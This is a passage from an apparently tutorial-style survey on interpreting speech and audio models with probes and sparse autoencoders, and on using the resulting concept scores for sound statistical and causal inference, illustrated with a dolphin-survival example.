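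A word still has no fixed pattern in this table. Speakers differ in tempo as well as in voice, so "seven" may take up 60 frames or only 30. Sounds also change with their neighbours. The "k" in "key" differs from the "k" in "coo" because the speaker's mouth is already preparing for the vowel. A program also cannot separate words just by cutting the recording at the pauses. Malan, van Niekerk and Kamper (2025) point out in *Should Top-Down Clustering Affect Boundaries in Unsupervised Word Discovery?* that speech has no obvious silences between words. A short silence may also fall inside a word, as when the lips close for the "p" in "octopus".

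### Reading phonemes and words with the help of transcripts

The labelled route starts with recordings and their transcripts. An alignment program finds the start and end times of each word and each phoneme, a speech sound that can distinguish one word from another. Researchers then run the recordings through a trained network and fit a probe that predicts the phoneme or word from each frame's activations.

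Three networks appear in most of this work. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 learned from recordings alone, by predicting stretches of sound hidden during training. They produce one set of activations for every 20 milliseconds of audio. Whisper, a transcription model from OpenAI, learned from 680,000 hours of recordings paired with text.

In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained their own copies of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 and probed all 12 layers of each. The table gives the layer where each property was easiest to read and the probe's score there (1 is perfect).

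| Property | HuBERT: layer | HuBERT: score | wav2vec 2.0: layer | wav2vec 2.0: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch in hertz (R²) | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Pitch high or low for this speaker (F1) | 7 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Where one phoneme ends and the next begins (F1) | 4 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Which syllable has the stress (F1) | 7 | 0.87 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Which of 38 phonemes it is (F1) | 9 | 0.76 | 8 | 0.83 |

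Pitch in hertz is close to the input and easiest to read in the first layer. Phoneme boundaries can be read almost equally well at every depth, since finding one mainly requires detecting a sudden change in the sound. Identifying the phoneme requires context and works best in higher layers.

These layer numbers depend on how the network was trained. HuBERT's training has two stages, each with a fresh network and its own prediction targets. After the same number of training steps, phonemes were easiest to read at layer 5 in the first stage and layer 9 in the second. A researcher who moves to a different network therefore needs labels to find the right layer again.

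Words are harder to interpret than phonemes, because a probe could identify a word just from the phonemes in it. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, tested this on published versions of the same two networks. In HuBERT, a linear probe identified the phoneme in up to 87% of frames and the word, out of more than 8,000, in somewhat over 90%. They then estimated the average activation for each sequence of three phonemes and subtracted it from every frame with that sequence:

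h′ = h − (average activation for the three phonemes around this frame)

Accuracy fell, but in HuBERT's layers 9 and 10 it stayed well above the 50% achievable by guessing the word from the three phonemes. Those layers therefore combine information from a longer stretch of speech and make it available at every frame of the word. The 90% figure may overstate word recognition, because if frames from one spoken word were in both the training and the test data, the probe could partly have recognised the recording rather than the word.

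According to the earlier studies that *BrainWhisperer* (2026) builds on, Whisper's layers follow a similar order, from phonemes to words. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) adds that Whisper's middle layers are especially informative about unusual pronunciations, such as those of people with speech disorders. But the later layers contain information about the speaker and the room. In *Beyond Transcription* (2025), probes identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy at layer 25 and separated clean from noisy recordings with 90% accuracy at layer 27. If mostly women say a certain word in the training recordings, a detector for that word can respond to female voices instead, just as a notch detector can respond to scars.

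Probing only the end of a model can also miss information that is readable in earlier layers. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) examines a version of Google's Gemma 4 that takes in sound without a separate speech network. Probes could not read pitch at the input, but could read it almost fully by layer 4 (R² of 0.93). Phonemes became readable later, but the F1 score for them then fell to 0.13 at layer 24 and 0.08 at layer 48.

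### Speech units without transcripts

The simplest unsupervised method clusters the activations. K-means, for example, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each frame to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its frames, and repeats. A recording then becomes a series of cluster numbers, such as 17, 17, 203, 8. The ZeroSpeech challenges test whether systems that learn from speech without text can produce units like these that distinguish phonemes, and whether they can find whole words.

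The standard measure for phonemes is the ABX error. For example, A and X are two recordings of "bag" and B is a recording of "beg". The system makes an error if its representation of X is closer to B than to A, so guessing gives an error rate of 50%. In the harder version, X comes from a different speaker than A and B, so a system that mainly represents voices will do badly.

In *SpidR*, Poli, Luthra and colleagues (2025) built a network that learns its clusters during training. With different speakers, its error in telling phonemes apart was 3.7% on clean recordings and 5.0% on harder ones, compared with 4.0% and 6.5% for HuBERT. Replacing its activations with 256 cluster numbers raised the error to 6.3%, compared with 7.3% for HuBERT's clusters. So a program can learn to tell most phonemes apart without transcripts.

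Passing the ABX test doesn't show that the program has found the phonemes, because English has around 40 of them and 256 clusters can pass even if each phoneme is split among several. Poli and colleagues explain that existing units correspond more closely to phonemes in particular contexts, like the two kinds of "k", than to phonemes. Knowing the cluster removed only about 60% of the uncertainty about the phoneme. The evaluation also used some labels, since Poli and colleagues chose which layer of each network to use by its ABX error.

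The shortfall matters for later uses of the units. A language model trained on SpidR's clusters gave real words such as "brick" a higher probability than invented ones such as "blick" 72% of the time. Models trained on the text of the same audiobooks did better and improved more with additional data.

### Cutting speech into words

To find words, Malan and colleagues measure how much HuBERT's activations change from one frame to the next and put a boundary wherever the change peaks. They average the activations between neighbouring boundaries and cluster the averages, so each cluster should contain examples of one word.

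A word counts as correctly found only if its start and end are both within 20 milliseconds of the true ones. If a program divides "seven dolphins swim" into "seven", "dol", "phins" and "swim", two of its four pieces are correct and it has found two of the three words, for an F1 score of 57%. A second measure, normalised edit distance, compares the pronunciations within each cluster. Turning "wait" into "great" means replacing one phoneme and adding another. Dividing those two changes by the four phonemes in "great", the longer word, gives a distance of 50%. If every cluster contained only identical pronunciations, the average distance would be zero.

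| Language | Hours of speech | Word F1 (higher is better) | Edit distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45 | 24.0% | 32.9% |
| French | 24 | 17.2% | 47.9% |
| Mandarin | 2.5 | 22.7% | 71.4% |
| German | 25 | 10.9% | 44.3% |
| Wolof | 10 | 19.5% | 59.3% |

These results were among the best for methods without labels. A slower version, which removes boundaries that don't fit the clusters, did better on some languages and worse on others. By comparison, Whisper's largest version gets about 2 words in 100 wrong on clean English audiobooks, as Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. The measures differ because a transcriber doesn't have to locate word boundaries precisely, but that can't explain a gap this large.

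Even when Malan and colleagues supplied the true boundaries for another English collection, the edit distance was 31%. They recommended better clustering and representations. Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2025), in *Unsupervised lexicon learning from speech is limited by representations rather than clustering*, later separated the two causes and found that the main limit is how much the representations of the same word vary between recordings.

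Huo and Dunbar's labelled probe could identify most words at HuBERT's layer 9, yet word discovery on the same layer had an F1 score of only 16% to 18%. The activations contain information about words, but also much else, and without labels a program has no way to separate differences between words from differences between speakers or moods. Subtracting the phoneme averages improved the clusters slightly, though computing those averages requires phoneme labels.

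Many animals leave clear pauses between calls, which makes it easier to split a recording into individual calls. A biologist who clusters the calls still has to decide whether two clusters are different types of call or the same type from two individuals. Labelling the caller, where the recordings allow it, would at least show which clusters correspond to individual animals.

### Sparse autoencoders on speech and other sounds

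An SAE allows several features to be active in each frame, so one could represent the phoneme and another the voice. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 6,144 features on every layer of HuBERT and a small version of Whisper, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. On average, 50 features are active per frame.

Over half of the features reportedly recur when training starts from a different random seed. Two features count as the same if their active frames have an intersection over union above 0.5. For HuBERT, the share that recurs depends heavily on the layer and the kind of sound.

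| Test recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |
| Other sounds | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |

The claim therefore holds for speech in the late layers, and for music only at layer 10. HuBERT was trained on speech, so its results on bird calls will probably be closer to the bottom row. Features also differ between networks. Only 3% of the features in HuBERT's last layer had a counterpart in Whisper's.

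Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as laughter or the beginning of speech. One HuBERT feature detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6. No single feature reliably detected animal sounds or breathing. Automatic naming worked for birdsong and alarms but failed for details of speech. For example, a feature that responds to the syllable "ba" was described as "a man is speaking".

Aparin and colleagues also named a feature after a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames that activated the feature. Using these names, they classified 92% of frames correctly for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. But they counted a frame as correct if any one of its active features had the right name, even if others were wrong. This is a generous test, because dozens of features are active at once.

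### What it takes to erase a vowel

If the SAE had exactly one feature for each vowel, removing that feature should make the vowel unrecognisable. Aparin and colleagues tested this with recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. They removed features one after another, starting with those that best distinguished the letter "A" from the other vowels, and trained a new classifier after each removal.

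Erasing "A" almost completely meant removing 1,152 features, or 19% of the total. The classifier could still recognise the other vowels until more than 27% were removed. The features are therefore partly specific to "A", but "A" is spread over a large part of the dictionary.

In the reverse experiment, they started with no features and added the best ones, and one or two were enough to recognise a vowel. Both results can be true, because a feature can be sufficient for recognising a concept without being necessary. Suppose that 1,000 other features vary independently, and that the average of each differs between "A" and the other vowels by a tenth of its standard deviation. Each feature would be of little use alone, but their sum would differ by 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 standard deviations of one feature, and the standard deviation of the sum would be only √1,000, or about 32, in the same units.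 A classifier that used the sum would be right about 94% of the time if "A" and the other vowels were equally common.

The count also depends on the classifier. A classifier with a standard penalty on large weights could no longer identify the vowels once 160 to 400 features (3% to 6%) were removed. Aparin and colleagues prefer the classifier without the penalty because it can use whatever information remains, but having more features than training recordings made it unstable. The length of the recordings may also add to the count, since half a second of speech contains 25 frames, in which up to 1,250 different features can be active.

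The experiment is good evidence against there being one feature per vowel, but the 19% figure shouldn't be taken as the size of a concept. One good feature may be enough for a scientist who only wants to detect "A". If she wants to exclude the vowel and find what else in a recording predicts some outcome, removing that feature isn't enough, because the vowel can still be identified from the other features.

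### Steering Whisper

Changing features can also alter what a model does. Whisper sometimes transcribes speech that isn't there, for example when a recording contains only traffic noise. Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these errors, then shifted the 100 most relevant features away from the direction that predicted them. The share of recordings without speech that Whisper treated as speech fell from 37% to 11%, while its word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the shift removed nearly all the false detections, but Whisper then got 98% of words wrong.

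The follow-up study needed to steer only 25 features in the small version of Whisper. Under a different rule for counting errors, false detections fell from 73% to 14%, and English transcription became slightly worse. Chinese transcription became much worse, with the share of wrong characters rising from 22% to 79% on one collection. Passing the activations through the SAE, which had not been trained on Chinese speech, raised the share to 30% even without steering, and steering caused the rest of the increase. The features clearly influence whether Whisper reports speech, but it would be wrong to call them features for "no speech", because changing them also damages the transcription of real Chinese speech.

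### Pitch, loudness, timbre and music

Labels for some properties of sound take little effort to produce because a program can calculate them. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) used such programs to label 31 hours of music with pitch, loudness and timbre. They measured timbre by the spectral centroid, the average frequency weighted by energy. A sound with equal energy at 1,000 and 3,000 hertz has a centroid of 2,000 hertz.

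Linear probes on the SAE features identified the correct pitch out of 66 with 75% to 87% accuracy. Accuracy was 17% to 63% for loudness and 17% to 46% for timbre, each divided into 20 levels, depending on the underlying network. Paek and colleagues could also change a sound by adding a probe's weights to the features and decoding the result. In their examples, this altered the chosen property and left the others largely intact, so the same mapping can be used both to recognise a property and to change it.

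Measurements like these can help interpret features in medical models. *From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025) describes an SAE for a network that detects Parkinson's disease from speech. The SAE's features correlated with standard acoustic measures and showed that the network relied mainly on how fast the spectrum changes and how noise-like it is in quiet parts of the recording. A doctor could then ask whether these properties reflect the disease or the recording conditions.

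Musical concepts such as genre have no simple formula. In *Learning Unsupervised Hierarchies of Audio Concepts*, Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2022) point out that a listener learns little about a song's mood from seeing part of its spectrogram highlighted. They took their labels from 3,635 playlists on the streaming service Deezer, treating each playlist as a set of examples of one concept. Detectors built with the method behind concept activation vectors had an average accuracy of 83.8%. The network could not distinguish Japanese from British jazz, and it also had trouble with playlists of film soundtracks, which often have nothing audible in common.

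Szojak and Praher (2025), in *Concept-based Explanations for Music Emotion Recognition*, instead extracted concepts without labels, using non-negative matrix factorisation on a network that predicts the emotion of a piece. They played 13 people with musical training three excerpts that scored high for a concept and one that scored low. The listeners picked out the low-scoring excerpt 76% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but the rate for individual concepts ranged from 31% to 100%. The listeners' descriptions of the concept that everyone got right centred on genre. Szojak and Praher also tried to name concepts automatically by matching them to measured properties of the sound, but found that listeners don't describe music in those terms.

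### Sperm whale codas

Sperm whales exchange short series of clicks called codas, which biologists have traditionally classified by the number and timing of the clicks. In *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) used a generative network to look for other properties that might carry information. They chose a type of network that had already learned meaningful units from human speech.

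The network is a GAN, like Ludwig and Mullainathan's face generator, but its generator also receives a short code, which another network is trained to recover from the sound. The generator is therefore trained both to produce realistic codas and to give each code an effect that the other network can detect. Beguš and colleagues then set parts of the code to values far outside the training range, which exaggerates their effects, and measured how the sounds changed.

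The number of clicks and the regularity of their timing changed, as biologists would have expected. So did acoustic properties that the traditional classification ignores, such as the average frequency. This suggested a new hypothesis, that whales may also communicate through the frequency content of their clicks. But the training rewards only realistic sounds and recoverable codes, and a property can meet both requirements merely because it varies in the recordings, even if whales don't use it to communicate.

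Beguš, Gero and others followed up the hypothesis in the recordings themselves. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (2025), they describe two recurring patterns, which they call "a" and "i" by analogy with human vowels. The "a" pattern has one spectral peak and the "i" pattern has two. Codas with the same click timing can have either pattern, but the traditional classification, which is based on timing, would treat them as identical.

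Biologists dispute whether these patterns should be called vowels. A click's spectrum can depend on the recorder's position and the direction the whale is facing, and even a real difference in how the whale makes the sound might mean nothing to other whales. Finding the patterns in several animals makes a fault in a single recorder a less likely explanation, but doesn't show that whales listen for them. Researchers could test that by playing whales two codas with the same timing but different spectra, and checking whether the whales respond differently.

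## From concept scores to findings about the world

Suppose the biologist now has 10,000 unlabelled photographs and a notch detector that passes her tests. Whether she trained the detector on labels, found it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or built it from captions, it still makes mistakes, and those mistakes become part of her result if she simply counts its outputs.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

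Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to remove this bias with a small set of human labels. To estimate the average of a quantity Y, such as the share of galaxies with spiral arms, they combine a detector f, a large number N of unlabelled images and a small number n of labelled ones:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃_i) − (1/n) Σ (f(X_i) − Y_i)

The first term is the detector's average output on the unlabelled images X̃_i, and the second is its average error on the labelled images X_i.

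Suppose a detector classifies 30% of 10,000 unlabelled galaxies as spiral. On 500 labelled galaxies it classifies 28% as spiral, while people classify only 24% that way. The detector's figure is 4 percentage points too high, so the corrected share is 26%. The 95% confidence interval is

26% ± 1.96 × √( σ²_(f−Y) / n + σ²_f / N )

where σ²_(f−Y) is the variance of the detector's errors and σ²_f the variance of its answers. More labels reduce the first source of uncertainty and more unlabelled images reduce the second. If the detector's errors on the labelled galaxies were 25 false alarms and 5 missed spirals, the results would be:

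| Method | Estimate | Margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 24% | ±3.7 points |
| Detector corrected with labels | 26% | ±2.3 points |

The detector alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred on a biased value. Most of the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the 500 labels, so even unlimited unlabelled images would only reduce its margin of error to 2.1 points.

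Angelopoulos and colleagues used real data to count how many labels a researcher needs to reach a conclusion. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels with the correction method and 449 with labels alone. Showing that the Amazon lost forest between 2000 and 2015 took 21 labels instead of 35, a useful reduction because most of those labels require a visit to the site. In a study of gene expression the reduction was proportionally smaller, from 900 labels to 764. In every application, intervals computed from uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

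An inaccurate detector can make the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. If the same 4-point gap came from 70 false alarms and 50 missed spirals, the margin would widen to ±4.4 points. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduces a weight λ that multiplies the detector's outputs in both terms. Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves only the labels. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ guarantees that it is at least as precise as using the labels alone. For this poor detector, the best λ is about a third, which gives a margin of ±3.5 points.

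The detector also must not be trained on the labels used to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that otherwise its errors on those labels will be unusually small and the interval too narrow. A researcher with few labels can still use them for both training and correction with the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It divides the labelled images into groups, trains a detector on all but one group, measures its errors on the group left out, and repeats this for each group. On galaxy images, this gave narrower intervals than reserving a tenth of the labels for training.

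The basic formula also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same population. Angelopoulos and colleagues relaxed this assumption to count plankton in underwater images from 2014, using labels from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the images. They assumed that plankton looked the same in both years, so the detector's error rates would stay the same. Suppose a detector flags 90% of plankton and 20% of everything else, and it flags 34% of the new images. The true share p then satisfies 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.34, so p is 20%. The biologist could use this method for notches from one summer to the next, unless a new camera made them look different.

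A concept that a program discovered without labels needs the same correction, which requires some labels. The biologist can reuse the photographs she labelled to check her definition of the new mark, if she picked them at random. Without these labels, she can report only that a certain SAE score is related to survival, and colleagues without her SAE could not check this.

### Spending the labels well

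If only 1% of fins have the new mark, 500 random photographs will contain about five examples. Active statistical inference addresses this by having people label more of the images on which the model is uncertain. To correct for the uneven selection, each labelled image is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so one with a 10% chance counts ten times. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) builds on this method so that researchers can check the interval as labels come in and stop once it is narrow enough. If they used the data to decide when to stop with an ordinary interval, it could be less reliable than its stated confidence level.

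Two other recent extensions handle several detectors. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) sends each item to detectors that suit the budget, then collects human labels where the most uncertainty remains. *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) weights several sources of machine labels to make the result as precise as possible. A third extension, *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026), estimates averages at a chosen point, such as the death rate among dolphins with a particular fin length.

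The extension to repeated observations may be the most important one for biologists. Ten photographs of one dolphin provide less evidence than photographs of ten different dolphins, because a scar that causes one detection error will probably cause others. If errors on the same animal have a correlation of 0.5, then 500 labelled photographs of 50 dolphins contain about as much information about the average error as 91 photographs of different animals. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that standard confidence intervals exclude the true value far too often in such data, and gives formulas that account for the grouping. Researchers can then label a few photographs of each animal instead of every photograph of some animals.

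### When the errors differ between groups

The biologist mainly wants to compare dolphins that died with dolphins that survived. If her detector overestimates the share of notched fins by 4 percentage points in both groups, the difference between them is still right. If it overestimates by 6 points in one group and 2 in the other, the difference is wrong by 4 points.

Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, show that this problem can spoil even a randomised experiment. They put one of two kinds of microparticle, chosen at random, on one ant in each group of three, then filmed the group to test whether the kind of particle affects how much the other two ants groom the treated ant. The dataset has 44 videos, according to *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025). A detector can label grooming in the unannotated frames.

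If a detector is wrong in a share ε of all frames, the estimated effect can be off by as much as ε divided by the smaller group's share of the frames. It is off by that much if all the errors are in one group and go in the same direction. With 95% accuracy, the estimate can be off by 10 percentage points (0.05/0.5) if the groups are equal, and by 50 if one group supplies a tenth of the frames. After comparing 6,480 models on the ant videos, Cadei and colleagues concluded that classification accuracy is no substitute for checking the estimated effect.

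They also advise against turning scores into yes-or-no answers. Suppose the detector correctly gives every frame a 30% chance of grooming with one particle and 40% with the other. The average scores differ by 10 points, as they should. With a cut-off of 0.5, every frame becomes "no grooming" and the effect disappears. (This advice assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. It doesn't apply to raw CLIP scores, for example, or to bottleneck scores distorted by leakage.)

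The biologist can guard against unequal errors by labelling random photographs from both groups and correcting each group separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues did something similar with proteins, correcting two shares and then combining them into an odds ratio. Cadei and colleagues also recommend choosing at random which frames to label. Experts often annotate whole recordings one after another, and a detector trained on the first few may fail on later ones made under different conditions.

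### Testing thousands of features

Suppose the biologist has no concept in mind and tests all 16,384 features of an SAE for a difference between dolphins that died and dolphins that survived. At the usual 5% level, about 0.05 × 16,384 = 819 features will pass by chance even if none is related to survival. Retesting the best one on the same photographs doesn't help, because she chose it for the difference that the test would measure.

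A simple remedy is to split the animals into two halves before looking at the results, search for features in one half and test them in the other. All photographs of one dolphin must go into the same half, or a feature that only recognises that individual could pass both times. If the biologist tests 20 features at the 5% level, about one would pass by chance, so she should test each at the 0.05/20 = 0.25% level. The same check would suit the hypotheses about headlines that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) drew from SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The biologist should also test the named property itself, since the name may not fit the feature well.

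If only a few dolphins died, splitting the data leaves very few deaths in each part. She could instead use all the animals and a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which leaves about 0.0003% for each feature. A difference then has to be about 4.7 times its standard error, compared with about 2 for a single test. This keeps the probability of even one false finding below 5%, but may miss real differences.

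Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses a less strict rule to test about 10,000 SAE features of texts at once. The researcher chooses a number k, and the procedure limits the probability of k or more false findings. With k = 5, for example, it tolerates up to four false findings, which lets it detect weaker effects. A language model then describes the significant features, and the procedure checks these descriptions on texts the model has not seen. Carlson argues that automation gives researchers fewer opportunities to steer the analysis towards a result they like, whereas Ludwig and Mullainathan's procedure requires judgement. Ludwig and Mullainathan guarded against this risk by setting some data aside.

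Another option is to limit the expected share of false findings. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that keep their correlations with each other but have no relation to the outcome beyond what the real features explain. A classifier receives both the features and their copies. If W_j is the weight of feature j minus the weight of its copy, ignoring signs, the method keeps features with W_j ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

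(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −τ) / (number of features with W_j ≥ τ) ≤ q

A useless feature should score higher than its copy about as often as it scores lower, so the count in the numerator estimates how many of the kept features are useless. With q = 10%, the method kept 129 of 512 features of a small language model as related to whether a film review was positive. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious, but failing a strict test doesn't show that a feature is useless. The copies are also generated as if the features were normally distributed, which is a poor fit for SAE features because they are mostly zero.

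If the biologist only wants to know whether the two groups differ at all, she can run one test instead of thousands. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) describes training a program to tell treatment texts from control texts and comparing how well it does with the real group labels and with shuffled ones. If only 9 of 999 shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is 0.01. The test works with any program but doesn't show what the difference is.

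### More data can mean more false leads

Another problem remains even after controlling for chance findings. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) calls it a paradox. SAE features rarely represent only one thing, so a treatment that changes one behaviour also slightly shifts many features that mainly represent other things. Suppose it shifts 1,000 such features by a tenth of their standard deviation. About one of these features will pass the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 tests with 500 animals in each group, and almost all of them will with 10,000 in each group. The shifts are real, but a scientist who took the longer list at face value would conclude that the treatment had about a thousand effects when it had only one.

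Mencattini and colleagues therefore search step by step. Their program picks the significant feature with the largest effect, tests the others again while holding that feature constant, and repeats the process until no other feature is significant. They report finding the effect of the treatment in the ant videos without telling the program which behaviour to look for. The method works best if the first feature follows the behaviour closely. If that feature is a noisy measure, holding it constant leaves some of the behaviour's influence in the other features, which become significant again with enough data.

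A feature can also differ between the groups because the particles themselves are visible in the video. Mencattini and colleagues let experts decide which differences are scientifically interesting.

### Use, association and cause

"Notches matter for survival" can mean that the model uses notches to predict survival, that notches predict survival in the population, or that notches cause deaths. Each of these claims can be true without the other two.

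| The only true claim | How this could happen |
|---|---|
| The model uses notches | Most training photographs of notched dolphins come from a year with an epidemic, so the model predicts more deaths for them. In the population, notches are unrelated to survival. |
| Notches predict survival | Old dolphins have more notches and die more often. The model judges age by scars and ignores notches, which do no harm. |
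| Notches cause deaths | Notches make swimming harder, but most notched dolphins live in a safer bay, which hides the effect. The photographs don't show the bay, and the model ignores notches. |

To test the first claim, researchers change the concept inside the model or in its input and see whether the prediction changes. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares this with geneticists switching off a gene. A negative result can be misleading. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found SAE features in a toy model whose removal had no effect, although pushing the activations along the same direction changed the output. Removing the features had no effect because the SAE had failed to register the concept.

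The second claim is about the population, so testing it requires real photographs and corrected scores. A property descriptor or a direct comparison of death rates can test it, regardless of what the model uses.

The third claim needs an experiment or further assumptions. In the example with the two bays, suppose that half of the dolphins live in each bay and that these are the yearly death rates:

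| | Without a notch | With a notch |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bay | 2% | 5% |
| More dangerous bay | 6% | 9% |
| All dolphins, if 7/8 of the notched and 1/8 of the others live in the safer bay | 5.5% | 5.5% |

A notch adds 3 points to the risk in each bay, but the overall rates are identical. If W is the bay, the adjustment formula recovers the effect by giving both groups the same mixture of bays:

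E[Y | do(C = c)] = Σ_w E[Y | C = c, W = w] × P(W = w)

Here do(C = c) means that someone sets the concept to c, rather than observing that value. The formula gives (5 + 9)/2 = 7% with a notch and (2 + 6)/2 = 4% without. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a common interpretation method, the partial dependence plot, does the same calculation with a model's predictions. The plot identifies a causal effect if the model is optimal and its other inputs account for everything that influences both notches and survival. Those inputs must not include consequences of the notch, such as an infection, or the estimate will miss part of the effect.

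Some of the things to adjust for may be visible only in the images. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) handles the same problem in texts by adjusting for a small set of SAE features related to the treatment. A biologist could try this with photographs, but no method can adjust for a difference between the bays that isn't reflected in her data.

### Changing a concept without leaving the real world

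A biologist can also try to find out what notches do by painting one out of a photograph, but whether the new prediction means anything depends on what normally varies with notches. Suppose that in the training photographs every notched dolphin also has scars and no other dolphin does, and that 10% of the notched and scarred dolphins die, compared with 2% of the rest. One model might add 8 percentage points to the predicted risk of death for a notch, while a second model adds them for scars. The two models are equally accurate on real photographs, but when the biologist paints out the notch and leaves the scars, the first predicts 2% and the second 10%. The data contain no scarred dolphins without notches, so she has no reason to believe either prediction.

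Scientists therefore need altered images that could be real ones. Freiesleben and colleagues express this as a search among realistic inputs x′ for the one that minimises

d(m(x′), y) + λ × d(x, x′)

where y is the prediction of interest and d measures distance. In the school records, such a search might show that a weak student with six absences would have a better expected grade with three. Many different changes may do equally well, and choosing among them takes knowledge of the subject. The result is still an association, which can suggest a cause for an experiment to test.

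The question determines which other features should change along with the concept. If the biologist wants to know how notched dolphins differ from others, age and scars should change too, and comparing real photographs automatically includes those differences. If she is asking about dolphins of the same age, the altered picture should keep the signs of age but adjust the fin's shadow. Generative models can produce such pictures, but Freiesleben and colleagues note that these models often take a lot of computing power and that much existing software still varies one feature without regard to the rest.

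Some examples are meant to break the normal pattern. The impossible dolphin with scars and no notch immediately shows an auditor which of the two models uses notches. The blue jays with yellow crowns exposed faulty detectors in the same way.

An unusual combination can also be useful when people or animals respond to the image or sound itself. Editing a video can change how viewers react to it, whereas editing a photograph can't change whether a dolphin survived. This is because causes act between things in the world and not between pixels, as *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) emphasises. In *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments*, Nakamura, Breuer and colleagues (2026) estimate effects on viewers from existing videos, using a generative model's internal summary of each video to adjust for its other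 content. To check such methods, they built a benchmark of 10,000 Super Mario levels played by AI agents, in which they know the true effects.

A playback experiment with sperm whale codas could likewise use combinations of timing and spectrum that whales never produce. The whales might react merely because the sound is artificial, so the researchers should also play codas that were processed with the same editing software but kept their original spectrum.
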